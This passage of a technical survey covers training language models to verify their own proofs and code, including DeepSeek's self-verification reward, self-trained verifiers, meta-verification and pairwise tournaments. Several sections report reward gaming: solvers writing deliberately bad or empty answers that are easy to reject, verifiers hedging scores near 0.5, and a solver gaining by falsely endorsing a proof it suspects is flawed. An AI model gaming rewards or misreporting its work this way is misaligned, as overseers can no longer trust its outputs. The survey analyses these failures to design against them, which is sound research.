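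R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the accuracy of the solver's own score, 1 − |own score − verifier's score|, multiplied by the quality of its critique. The table shows six cases in which the format is correct.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Solver's own score | Quality of the solver's critique | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | any | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 (invented fault) | 0 |
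| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | any | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A complete proof earns a reward of at least 0.76, and a fatally flawed one earns at most 0.24. The solver therefore can't gain by writing bad proofs that are easy to reject, which is what the model did in one variant of PAG.

The reward favors honesty less strongly when a flaw is hard to find. Suppose the solver assigns probability *p* to its proof being completely correct and 1 − *p* to its being fatally flawed. Endorsing the proof adds 0.24*p* to its expected reward. Rejecting it adds 0.24(1 − *p*)*q*, where *q* is the chance that the faults it reports are the real ones. If *q* is 1, rejecting the proof gives the higher expected reward whenever *p* is below 0.5. If the solver can locate the flaw only one time in four, *p* must be below 0.2. A solver that is 70% sure its proof is flawed, but can't identify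 the flaw, would then have a higher expected reward if it called the proof perfect.

The reward also covers the whole response, so it has the same credit assignment problem as FABSVer's. Rewarding an honest critique of a flawed proof can make the flawed proof more likely too.

The final model both solves problems and verifies its own solutions, but during training a separate checkpoint of the verifier scores the solver's work. In each round, DeepSeek first trained the verifier, then trained a copy of it as the solver. From the second round on, the new verifier started from a checkpoint that combined both skills. Because a separate network scores its work, the solver can't raise its reward simply by rating its own work highly.

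### Labels without experts

As the solver improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to score its proofs. DeepSeek gradually automated the labeling:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives *m* opinions. The critique counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least *k* of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no critique reports a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1. DeepSeek discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

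Repetition helps catch flaws that the verifier detects only occasionally. If it detects a flaw in 10% of attempts, 64 attempts will catch the flaw at least once 99.9% of the time. But if the verifier reports a nonexistent flaw in 5% of its critiques of a correct proof, 64 critiques will contain at least one false report 96% of the time. The second step is meant to remove these false reports.

That step assumes that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to judge solutions to research-level problems. Its AUC was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged one proposed fault at a time. The tasks and their labels differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

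Automatic labels replaced the experts entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figures. The procedure can't catch a flaw that the verifier never detects. A proof with such a flaw gets a score of 1, and the next verifier is trained to accept the proof.

### Refinement and contest results

DeepSeek used the finished model in two kinds of verify-and-refine loop. In the simpler one, the model writes a proof and a critique, then reads both and tries again. It stops when it gives its proof a perfect score or after eight attempts.

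In the larger search, a single model starts by writing 64 proofs of each problem and 64 critiques of each proof, or 4,096 critiques per problem before the first revision. It keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight critiques, preferably ones that report faults. It then writes a revised proof for each proof-critique pair and adds these to the pool. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

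| Test | Method | Scored by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league | one attempt | DeepSeek's verifier | ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist 2024, 31 problems | simple loop | DeepSeek's verifier | scores rise with more attempts |
| IMO 2025, 6 problems | large search | experts | 5 solved |
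| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024, 6 problems | large search | experts | 4 solved, 1 partly |
| Putnam 2024, a US undergraduate contest, 12 problems | large search | experts | 11 solved, 118 of 120 points |

The first two results are weaker evidence because DeepSeek had trained its solver to satisfy an earlier version of this verifier, while the competing models had no such training. The expert scores don't have this problem. Both olympiad results are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that year's Putnam was 90.

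Experts scored only the proof that the model rated highest for each problem. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs for fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that for the other problems the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs. This is good evidence of self-verification on hard problems, though it covers only 24 problems and Shao and colleagues don't give a figure for how often the model found the faults. They also report no contest results without the meta-verifier or the reward for self-assessment, so the contribution of each is unknown.

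### A verifier that learns from a better-informed copy

DeepSeek's method needs experts to score critiques. Wu and Raghunathan avoid this need with self-trained verification, which relies on flaws being easier to find when one can compare the solution with a correct one.

They use the same model in two roles. The teacher sees the problem, the attempted solution and a reference solution. The student sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a critique, and at each token the method compares its probabilities for the next token with the teacher's. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

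loss = distance between student and teacher + λ × loss from verdict rewards.

In Tina's problem, the student might begin "The mistake is in the" and favor "multiplication" as the next word. The teacher has the reference solution, which includes 9 + 8 + 5 = 22, and might favor "sum". The student then learns something about where the error is, which it couldn't learn from the label "incorrect" alone. After training, the student works without the reference solution.

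Wu and Raghunathan tested this with Qwen3-8B as both solver and verifier. They used two sets of about 150 mathematics problems. The solver had solved each "hard" problem in fewer than 20% of 32 earlier attempts and had failed all 32 on each "hardest" problem. In the test, the solver revised its answer until the verifier accepted it, for up to 20 rounds. They repeated the experiment on science questions with a verifier trained the same way.

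| Problems | Qwen3-8B with untrained verifier (%) | Qwen3-8B with self-trained verifier (%) | Qwen3-32B, no verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, hard | 20.6 | 27.4 | 17.8 |
| Mathematics, hardest | about 2.8 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Science, hard | 11.4 | 42.4 | 25.1 |
| Science, hardest | 2.1 | 21.0 | 8.9 |

The 2.8% figure is calculated from a reported twofold gain. Accuracy doubled only on the hardest mathematics problems and rose by a third on the hard ones. The comparison with Qwen3-32B is uneven because the smaller model could make up to 21 attempts. The gains are much larger in science, where the untrained verifier had added almost nothing.

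Of two alternatives tried on the mathematics problems, rewarding only correct verdicts helped slightly, and training the student to imitate the teacher's critiques didn't help at all. Wu and Raghunathan say imitation failed because the student practiced on the teacher's text but had to continue its own text at test time.

To isolate the effect of the critique, they replaced every verdict with the correct one and varied only the critique. On the hard mathematics problems, critiques from the untrained model raised final accuracy by 5.2 points compared with only stating that the solution appeared incorrect. Critiques from the self-trained verifier added another 3.2 points. This contradicts Stechly and colleagues' suggestion that the content of a critique matters little if the verdicts are reliable.

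The trained critiques still contain mistakes. In one problem, a watch loses 2½ minutes a day, and the solver gets the wrong answer by treating 140 hours on the watch as 140 hours of real time. The self-trained verifier rejects the answer, but its critique marks the figure of 140 hours as incorrect and then recalculates it as 140. The difference between the watch and the actual time appears only later in the critique.

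Learning from a teacher with extra information also has known weaknesses, although the evidence comes from training solvers. In an experiment in *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), showing a model the reference solution changed its predictions at every token, including those that were already right. A critique matched to each step changed only the wrong ones, and training with it gave 5.27 points higher accuracy. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026), much of the gain for Qwen models appeared when the teacher had no reference, and a clean reference solution added only about 1.3 points. Wu and Raghunathan's comparisons don't include a teacher without a reference, but their critique experiment shows that the student learned something useful from the teacher.

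### Training the solver with feedback

The self-trained verifier starts as a copy of the solver, but its weights change while the solver's stay fixed. Wu and Raghunathan then trained the solver, keeping the verifier fixed, in a procedure they call verifier-in-the-loop training. The solver answers, receives a critique, revises its answer, and earns a reward if the final answer is correct.

The experiment began with a solver that ordinary RLVR could no longer improve. Although the reward did not depend directly on the solver's first attempts, training with feedback raised their accuracy, before any critique, from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard ones. The same amount of additional RLVR produced no gain.

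The next table shows how much of this came from the trained verifier. The figures are averages over the two sets of mathematics problems.

| Further training of the solver | Uses reference solutions | First attempt (%) | After 20 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| feedback from the solver itself | no | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| continuing from the first half of a reference solution | yes | 29.1 | 38.5 |
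| feedback from the self-trained verifier | yes | 31.2 | 43.3 |

The solver's own feedback produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts, so most of the improvement came from practicing revision rather than from better critiques. Better critiques mattered more over 20 rounds, where they added about 4 points. A solver trained only for its first attempt did better by drawing fresh samples than by revising from feedback, while the solver trained with feedback did better by revising.

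### Conflicting results on meta-verification

Wu and Raghunathan also tried rewarding the verifier for the quality of its critiques, as DeepSeek had done, and found little effect. They didn't have DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to grade the critiques.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different measurements. DeepSeek showed that the reward improved critiques, while Wu and Raghunathan measured whether the solver eventually reached the right answer. DeepSeek's verdicts didn't become more accurate either.

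GPT-5.2 may also have been a poor substitute for DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which DeepSeek trained on expert scores. GPT-5.2 had no such training for this task. When Kong and colleagues asked it to judge proofs, it rejected only 51% of the flawed ones for sound reasons. Grading a critique should be easier than writing one, but a grader that can't find the real flaw may accept a made-up one that sounds plausible.

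The verifier's size could matter even with a perfect grader. Reinforcement learning can reinforce good critiques only if the verifier sometimes writes them. On a problem that an 8-billion-parameter model never solves, all its critiques may be wrong and earn the same low reward. A teacher with the reference solution gives the verifier a training signal at every token, even if the verifier has never found the flaw.

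Kong and colleagues ran a more direct test with a 35-billion-parameter model. They rewarded one version only for its verdicts and a second version for its reasons as well, using a grader that could read the experts' annotations. On 94 held-out proofs, the first version rejected 67.3% of the flawed ones and the second rejected 72.1%, a difference of fewer than five proofs. Both accepted about 66% of the valid ones.

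So rewarding the reasons probably helps if the grader has an accurate account of what is wrong with the proof. In the experiment with GPT-5.2, one substitute failed with one small model, which is weak evidence against the method in general.

### When several critiques disagree

A verify-and-refine loop that asks for several critiques needs a rule for combining them. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reject a proof if any critique reports an error. In their tests, majority voting hardly improved on a single check.

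Suppose a verifier detects a certain flaw in 30% of its critiques. Out of 12 critiques, a majority will mention the flaw only 4% of the time, but at least one will mention it 99% of the time. However, a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a fault in a correct proof also grows to 46% over 12 critiques, so acting on a single report suits verifiers that seldom make this error.

Huang and colleagues examined cases where a verifier rejected a proof that human annotators had marked as correct. Of the ten objections they reviewed from Gemini 3 Pro, eight identified critical errors that the annotators had missed, and two were nonsense. Of the 20 from Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, 18 were nonsense. Benchmarks based on such labels can therefore underrate a strong verifier.

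They also had Gemini 3 Pro solve the six problems of IMO 2025 and check its own proofs. It scored 13 of 42 points without a loop and 17 with 12 checks of the whole proof in each round. It scored 22 with a version that checks the whole proof, then its halves, then smaller parts, and stops as soon as it finds an error. This version used a quarter fewer tokens than the 12 checks, though still nearly eight times as many as a single attempt. Most of the gain came from one problem, where the score rose from 0 to 7, but the score on another fell from 6 to 4.

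Nie and colleagues keep the search for errors but add a filter much like DeepSeek's meta-verifier. In their system, OSVerify, one agent divides a solution into parts and proposes possible errors. A second agent classifies each proposed error as unreal, minor or substantial, and the system rejects any solution with a confirmed substantial error. They trained the second agent by reinforcement learning, using labels from an untrained copy that was given the reference answer. Like Wu and Raghunathan's training, this uses a version of the same model that has extra information.

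The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method accepted with gpt-oss-120b when allowed to reject at most 5% of valid ones.

| Method | Putnam problems (%) | Hard2Verify (%) | Research problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole solution | 61.6 | 30.8 | 64.1 |
| OSVerify | 29.6 | 15.3 | 42.0 |
| OSVerify with trained second agent | 10.4 | 16.8 | 37.7 |

Nie and colleagues chose the cutoffs on the same solutions they used for testing. Each set had at most 50 valid solutions, so the limit allowed only one or two wrong rejections. The solutions came from other sources, so the results don't measure self-verification. But searching for errors and confirming them separately worked much better than repeated votes on the whole solution.

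### Verifiers in mathematical research

Research systems in 2026 rely heavily on these loops. The alternative is a formal proof that a program such as Lean can check line by line. For example, Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude and released as a Lean formalization, reportedly about 17 million lines long. But formal checking depends on libraries of definitions and theorems that people have to maintain, which *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) identifies as a bottleneck for advanced mathematics. Many systems therefore use language models to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose.

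Google DeepMind's Aletheia alternates between a generator, a verifier and a reviser. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits it with solving four open problems posed by Paul Erdős and 6 of the 10 research problems in a set called First Proof. A system for studying Turing machines, described in *At the Limits of Computability* (2026), uses one language model both to write informal proofs and to score them 0, 0.5 or 1. The system first tests each conjecture against recorded data and discards any that makes a wrong prediction, so the model only judges proofs of conjectures that have passed this outside check.

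Liu describes Rethlas, which gives the solver and the verifier different information. The solver keeps its notes and failed attempts from round to round. Each new verifier sees only the proof and its references, so the solver's reasoning can't influence it. The loop ends when a verifier finds no errors or gaps. In one case, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof of a statement about algebraic groups, while Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, proved it in 44 minutes. Rethlas can also search millions of published theorems, so the verifier may account for only part of this success.

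The accepted proof still contained a mistake. It needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, and Rethlas requires the solver to quote every outside theorem in full. The solver instead cited a related theorem from a freely available survey, whose statement didn't include the part the proof needed. The verifier, which is supposed to check references, missed this.

Such errors are more serious when a system builds on its own results. Danus, a larger system, runs several solvers in parallel. When a verifier accepts a statement, Danus stores it as a fact that the other solvers can use. *Turing Agent* (2026) points out that the verifier is a language model, not a formal proof checker. In one project, Danus accumulated 3,157 facts, and the main theorem depended on 499 of them. If each accepted fact had an independent 1% chance of being false, a proof using 499 of them would have a 99% chance of containing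 at least one false fact. Danus can withdraw a false fact and everything that depends on it, but only after the error has been found.

Liu, who helped develop these systems, says that Danus occasionally gives false positives and that this was one reason for building OSVerify. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude and GPT-6 Astra found no errors in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. OSVerify found one while running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model older than GPT-6 Astra. It also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the preprints' main conclusions held after revision.

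## Whether learning to verify makes a better solver

Wu and Raghunathan's solver, trained with a verifier's feedback, got better at first attempts, but it was still rewarded for its revised answers. Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, reporting that a model rewarded only for its verdicts solves problems about as well as one rewarded for its solutions. But they also report that training a model to solve problems does little to improve its verdicts.

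### From solving to verifying

Liu and colleagues, who developed RISE, measured solving and verification skills before and after training that rewarded only solutions. The table gives percentages averaged over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Base model (parameters) | Solving, before | Solving, after | Verifying, before | Verifying, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.1 | 24.0 | 20.2 | 26.8 |
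| 3 billion | 14.1 | 32.5 | 25.3 | 35.8 |
| 7 billion | 17.5 | 41.7 | 50.5 | 46.6 |

After training, the models seemed to accept most of their answers, and the largest accepted wrong answers more often than before. On AIME 2024, its solving accuracy rose from 2.1% to 12.1%, but its verification accuracy fell from 45.9% to 21.7%. It therefore rejected at least 45% of its wrong answers before training and at most 25% afterwards.

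Chen and colleagues tested the transfer by asking Qwen2.5-Instruct models to judge solutions from another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Verifier (parameters) | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
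| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The asymmetry is clear for the two smaller models. For the largest model, training to solve improved its verdicts almost as much as training to verify did.

The smallest model's gain may also be less impressive than it looks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which re-evaluated many published models under the same conditions, found that the model that wrote the solutions being judged averages 64% correct on six standard problem sets. If the test kept a similar mix of correct and incorrect solutions, a verifier that accepted everything would score about 64%.

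### From verifying to solving

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained each of the three Qwen2.5-Instruct models in two separate runs of 1,000 steps. One run rewarded the model only for correct solutions. In the other, the model wrote solutions and judged them, but was rewarded only for its verdicts. The method filtered the solutions and balanced correct and incorrect ones.

The experiment tests whether outcome labels can improve a model's solving when they are used only to reward its verdicts. It does not test whether a model can improve without labels, because the verdict reward depends on them.

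Across six sets of mathematics problems, the models trained to verify solved an average of 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, from smallest to largest, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for those trained to solve. The smallest model did better on all six sets when trained to verify. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 6.0 points higher on MATH-500 and 4.7 points higher on OlympiadBench when trained to verify than when trained to solve.

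These numbers don't show that either kind of training improved solving, because the main results leave out the untrained models. If 1,000 steps of training to solve had achieved nothing, training to verify could match that result without improving solving either.

### What the untrained models score

Other papers have tested the same three models on the same six problem sets. *A Sober Look* covers all six sets for the smallest and largest models. Liu and colleagues cover all three models on every set except AIME 2025. Scores on that set are available from *A Sober Look* for the smallest and largest models and from *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) for the middle one. The table gives the resulting averages, in percent, next to those of Chen and colleagues.

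| Model (parameters) | Untrained, *A Sober Look* | Untrained, Liu and colleagues, with AIME 2025 added | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.9 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3 billion | not tested | 25.2 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7 billion | 37.2 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Training to verify probably improved solving, but the size of the gain is unclear. It is about 4 points for the middle model and 1 to 3 for the largest. For the smallest, it could be anywhere from 1 to 9 points because the two evaluations of the untrained model disagree widely. On MATH-500, for example, that model scored 57.5% in one and 37.5% in the other. Liu and colleagues sampled at a fixed temperature (the setting that controls randomness), whereas *A Sober Look* tuned the settings for each model and found that temperature alone could shift scores by up to 15%.

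Graders also differ. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored about 35% on Minerva, a set of science problems, in both of these evaluations. But *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports 25.0% for it, close to the 25.3% that Chen and colleagues report after training to solve problems.

A comparison within one paper avoids these problems, and Chen and colleagues provide one for the smallest model, using majority voting over 32 answers. Averaging their results for four of the problem sets gives 23.1% for the untrained model, 23.4% after training to solve and 25.1% after training to verify. Voting can hide progress on single attempts, since making an answer more frequent changes nothing if that answer already wins the vote. Still, training to solve added only 0.3 percentage points in this test, so its result was easy to beat.

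That run's final scores were not unusually low. On the five sets that Liu and colleagues used, Chen and colleagues' models reached 24.0%, 32.6% and 43.1% after training to solve, compared with 24.0%, 32.5% and 41.7% for Liu and colleagues' solving-only models, which started from much weaker base models. Chen and colleagues' instruction-trained models had little to gain because they were already close to the level that this kind of training usually reaches at their size.

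The gains also varied by problem set. After training to solve, the largest model scored 70.9% on MATH-500, below every published score cited here for its untrained version. On AIME 2025, it scored 18.1%, compared with 5% to 7% for the untrained model. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, but it is a better test because its problems are newer, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had probably seen some of the MATH-500 problems before. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave that model only the first 40% of each problem's text, it still answered 15.2% of MATH-500 correctly but none of AIME 2025.

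### Combining the two kinds of training

Chen and colleagues also tried three ways of training one model on both tasks. Mixed training uses both rewards in every step. Staged training spends 400 steps on verification and then 600 on solving. Alternating training switches between the tasks, and each verification phase uses answers from the previous solving phase. The table shows average solving accuracy in percent.

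| Model (parameters) | Solving only | Verifying only | Mixed | Staged | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 38.7 | 40.3 |

Alternating training beat solving-only training at every model size, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. If solving and verifying teach different things, a model trained on both should do better than one trained on either alone. That was true of the smallest and largest models, but the middle one did just as well when trained only on verdicts.

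Mixed training lowered the largest model's average by 1.7 points, but this is weak evidence that the two rewards interfere with each other, because the average gives a 30-problem benchmark the same weight as a 500-problem one. The model solved more problems overall with mixed training. It lost 6.1 points on AMC23 and 8.3 on AIME 2025, about five problems in total, but gained 2.6 points on MATH-500, or 13 problems, and 2.7 on OlympiadBench.

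Liu and colleagues varied the amount of verification practice in RISE, from none to as much as the solving practice. Verification accuracy kept rising with more of this practice, while solving accuracy rose, dipped slightly and rose again. If learning to verify strongly influenced solving, solving accuracy would probably have risen more steadily.

### How verdicts could teach solving

One possible reason for the transfer is that the model often checks an answer by solving the problem again, so training it to verify also trains it to solve in the usual way. Suppose the model checks the correct answer, 14, by reworking Tina's problem. If it gets 14, it accepts the answer and receives the reward, and GRPO makes every step of the new solution more likely. If it gets 19, it rejects the answer and receives no reward.

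The training signal for solving is weaker when the answer under review is wrong. If that answer is 11, a model whose own calculation gives either 14 or 19 will reject it and earn the reward. The model misses the reward only if its calculation also gives 11. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solve the problem again, so learning to verify probably includes some practice at solving.

Verdicts can also provide a training signal when solutions don't, such as when all eight answers to a problem are wrong. If the model judges one of those answers eight times and rejects it three times, the three correct verdicts each get an advantage of +1.29 and the five wrong ones each get −0.77. How much this signal contributed depends on how many such answers the filter kept.

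Chen and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that the model learns to notice its errors while it is still solving. To test this, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions to 1,545 problems as partial solutions with mistakes added, which models then had to continue. The model trained to verify reached the correct answer far more often than the untrained model, while the model trained to solve did so only slightly more often.

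This is good evidence that training to verify changed how the model solves problems, and the comparison includes the untrained model. But as in Essential AI's test with the added "Wait," every partial solution contained a mistake, so a model that always started over would also do well. Also, GPT-4.1 planted the mistakes, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to notice.

### Shorter traces from learned verdicts

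In an earlier method, the model can't re-solve the problem in writing while verifying, because its verdicts contain no working. *VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained reasoning models on about 340,000 pairs of a problem and a solution, each labeled correct or incorrect. The models learned to respond with one of two fixed sentences, saying either that every step is correct or that there might be mistakes. Only the tokens of that response counted towards the loss, so the models didn't learn to imitate the solutions.

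The goal was to shorten reasoning traces. The table gives averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for three models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces.

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 10,407 | 7,264 | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 9,554 | 6,327 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 10,928 | 8,265 | 55.1 | 55.5 |

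Training the first model on short worked solutions instead saved slightly more tokens but lowered its accuracy to 57.5%.

The researchers then changed the responses to find out what the model was learning. Swapping the two sentences, so that correct solutions got the negative one, shortened traces on MATH-500 about as much as the original pairing did. So did replacing the sentences with "North" and "South". Assigning the responses at random did not shorten the traces. The effect therefore requires responses that separate correct from incorrect solutions, but the model doesn't need to learn to say "correct" more readily.

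In a smaller test of when the trained model re-examines its work, the researchers took correct solutions to 50 problems, cut each one just before its first "Wait" and measured the probability that the model would write that word next. Training on verdicts lowered this probability substantially for the correct solutions. When the researchers inserted an error such as 3 × 7 = 27, the probability was about 1% higher than in the original model. Training on short solutions lowered the probability in both cases. The model trained on verdicts had thus become more selective about when to check, at least for simple arithmetic slips.

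*VeriThinker* also reports small gains for models that don't write long traces. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 78.6% to 80.2% on MATH-500, and two specialized math models gained 2.6 and 3.2 points. Solving the problem again in writing can't explain these gains, though it may explain part of the gains in the newer experiment.

After training to verify, Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model needed only about a quarter as many tokens as after training to solve, and their 3-billion-parameter model about 60%. Much of the fourfold difference could come from solving-only training making solutions longer, as it did for R1-Zero, while nothing in training on verdicts would have lengthened them. Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to fewer pointless checks. But in the same test, *VeriThinker* barely shortened the solutions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 635 tokens to 577, because they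 were already short.

Shorter solutions can raise measured accuracy if an evaluation cuts off long ones, and *A Sober Look* found that tight output limits reduce scores considerably. Such limits could favor the model trained to verify over the one trained to solve, but they would not explain an advantage over an untrained model that already writes short solutions.

### Results from code and images

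*Critique-Coder* (2025) rewarded a model for correct code, for correct judgments of code, or for both, and found that rewarding both worked best. Training only on judgments gave worse results than training only on code, which the paper attributes to a mismatch between writing critiques and writing the solutions that the tests require. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on both scored 59.0, which was 2.4 points higher than with code training alone and 4.8 points higher than before training. On a set of logic problems, it scored 4.0 points higher than with code training alone.

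*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) supports the stronger claim in models that answer questions about images. Training a model only to choose the better of two responses, using reinforcement learning on about 40,000 examples, also made it better at answering questions. However, the model learned to pick the preferable response rather than to decide whether a single answer is correct, and the responses were not its own.

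There is little evidence from larger models. Chen and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, and *VeriThinker* tested models of up to 14 billion. In the newer experiment, training to verify beat training to solve by 1.5 points for the smallest model and 1.0 for the middle one, but did 0.5 points worse for the largest.

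## How joint training can raise reward without better answers

A model trained to judge its own answers can earn more reward without getting better at solving or judging. If a program compares each verdict with a true label, the model can make judging easier, for example by writing answers that are obviously wrong. If the model's own verdict is the reward, the model can earn more by accepting more answers.

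Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *V1* that two such failures can occur even with true labels when one model learns both to write programs and to compare them in pairs. They chose pairs because scoring answers individually had turned out to be a poor way to select among them.

### Why scores for single answers bunch together

Singh and colleagues first asked models to rate solutions one at a time from 1 to 10 and then picked the one with the highest rating. The models often gave most solutions the top rating, which the paper calls score saturation. In one programming problem, only 4 of 16 solutions were correct, but 12 received a 10, and the method picked a solution that was too slow for large inputs.

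They attribute this to the lack of a common scale. A model that sees one program has nothing to compare it with, while a model that sees two only has to decide which is better. When the model compared solutions to the same problem in pairs, it picked a correct one that used a faster algorithm.

The same thing happened with patches for real bug reports in Python projects. Two candidate patches added the same "if" line, but one left out the indentation the next line needed. When the patches were rated one at a time, the broken one ranked first. In all three published examples where only single ratings led to a wrong choice, the top-ranked patch was the first one the model had written, and many of the others were ranked in the order they were written. Tied ratings would produce this pattern.

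Comparing solutions can also mislead. In a fourth example, the model compared patches and preferred an elaborate one that changed two files and broke something else, while rating each patch separately led to the choice of a short one that worked.

### A tournament between solutions

Sixteen solutions form 120 pairs, too many to compare cheaply. The selection method, V1-Infer, makes between 16 and 48 comparisons. In each one, the model rates both solutions from 1 to 10, and the comparison gets the weight

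weight = max(|difference between ratings| ÷ 9, 0.1).

A solution's score is the weighted share of comparisons it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. If it beats one solution 9 to 3 and loses to another 6 to 7, the weights are 0.67 and 0.11, and its score is 0.67 ÷ 0.78 = 0.86. Weighting both comparisons equally would give 0.5.

The method first compares every solution with at least two others. It then repeatedly ranks the solutions and compares neighbors in the ranking, as a Swiss-system chess tournament does, because comparisons between near-equals are the most informative. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B solved 76.3% of 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems with this method and 72.5%, or five fewer problems, with random pairs.

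The table shows how many percentage points comparing solutions in pairs added over rating them individually, with 16 solutions per problem. CodeContests contains programming problems, and HMMT is a mathematics competition.

| Problem set | Number of problems | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | +7.3 | +6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, older problems | 279 | +8.6 | +4.3 |
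| HMMT 2025 | 30 | +10.0 | +6.7 |

The two gains on HMMT were three problems and two problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 26.3% of 300 reported bugs with its first patch, 28.3% with the patch it rated highest, and 33.3% with the patch that won the tournament.

Judging solutions in pairs can use up to three times as many verdicts as rating them individually, so part of these gains could come from extra computation. A test with equal numbers of model calls suggests that extra computation doesn't explain most of the advantage. With a total of 64 calls for writing and judging solutions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on programming problems with pairwise judging and 33% with individual ratings.

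### Rewarding comparisons during training

The training method, V1-PairRL, uses the same kind of joint objective as RISE and GRPO-Verif, but rewards comparisons instead of single verdicts. Singh and colleagues gave solving and comparing equal weight and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 24,000 programming problems for 150 steps. Unit tests label every solution as correct (y = 1) or incorrect (y = 0). The model compares two of its current solutions and gives each a score v, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each score earns

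1 − |v − y| if |v − y| is at most 0.2, and 0 otherwise,

and the comparison's reward is the average for the two solutions. If the first solution is correct and the second incorrect, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 earn 0.9. Scores of 0.9 and 0.4 earn only 0.45, because 0.4 is too far from 0.

The cutoff at 0.2 prevents what the paper calls the safe bet collapse, in which the verifier gives every solution a score near 0.5. Without the cutoff, a score of 0.5 would always earn a reward of 0.5 instead of nothing.

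The average reward doesn't favor the collapse to middling scores, which Singh and colleagues explain as a way to avoid being very wrong. If a solution has probability *p* of being correct, a score of 1 earns *p* on average and a score of 0 earns 1 − *p*, so one of the two always earns at least 0.5. Middling scores improve the average reward only for a verifier whose confident scores are usually wrong. For example, a verifier that accepts everything when 30% of solutions are correct earns 0.3. It could raise this to 0.5 by hedging, but rejecting everything would earn 0.7. The cutoff removes the reward for hedging. In the version of the method that judges single solutions, training without the cutoff also made the model worse at solving.

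The other failure is the empty solution loop. An empty program is easy to reject, so a verifier that judges two empty programs can earn the full reward, and the solver can drift towards writing them. In one variant of PAG, the solver also began to write bad first answers, but the reward for those answers came only from later turns. V1-PairRL rewards solutions directly, and an empty program earns nothing. One possible explanation for the drift is that when every solution to a problem fails, the solver gets no learning signal to correct this, while easy rejections continue to change the shared weights.

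V1-PairRL prevents the loop by training only on pairs that contain at least one correct solution, so the model can't earn a comparison reward on a problem without solving it at least once. As a result, the verifier never trains on pairs of wrong solutions, which are common on hard problems. This matters little for ranking, since neither choice would be right, but it makes a high score from the verifier weak evidence that a program works.

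### Gains at equal numbers of samples

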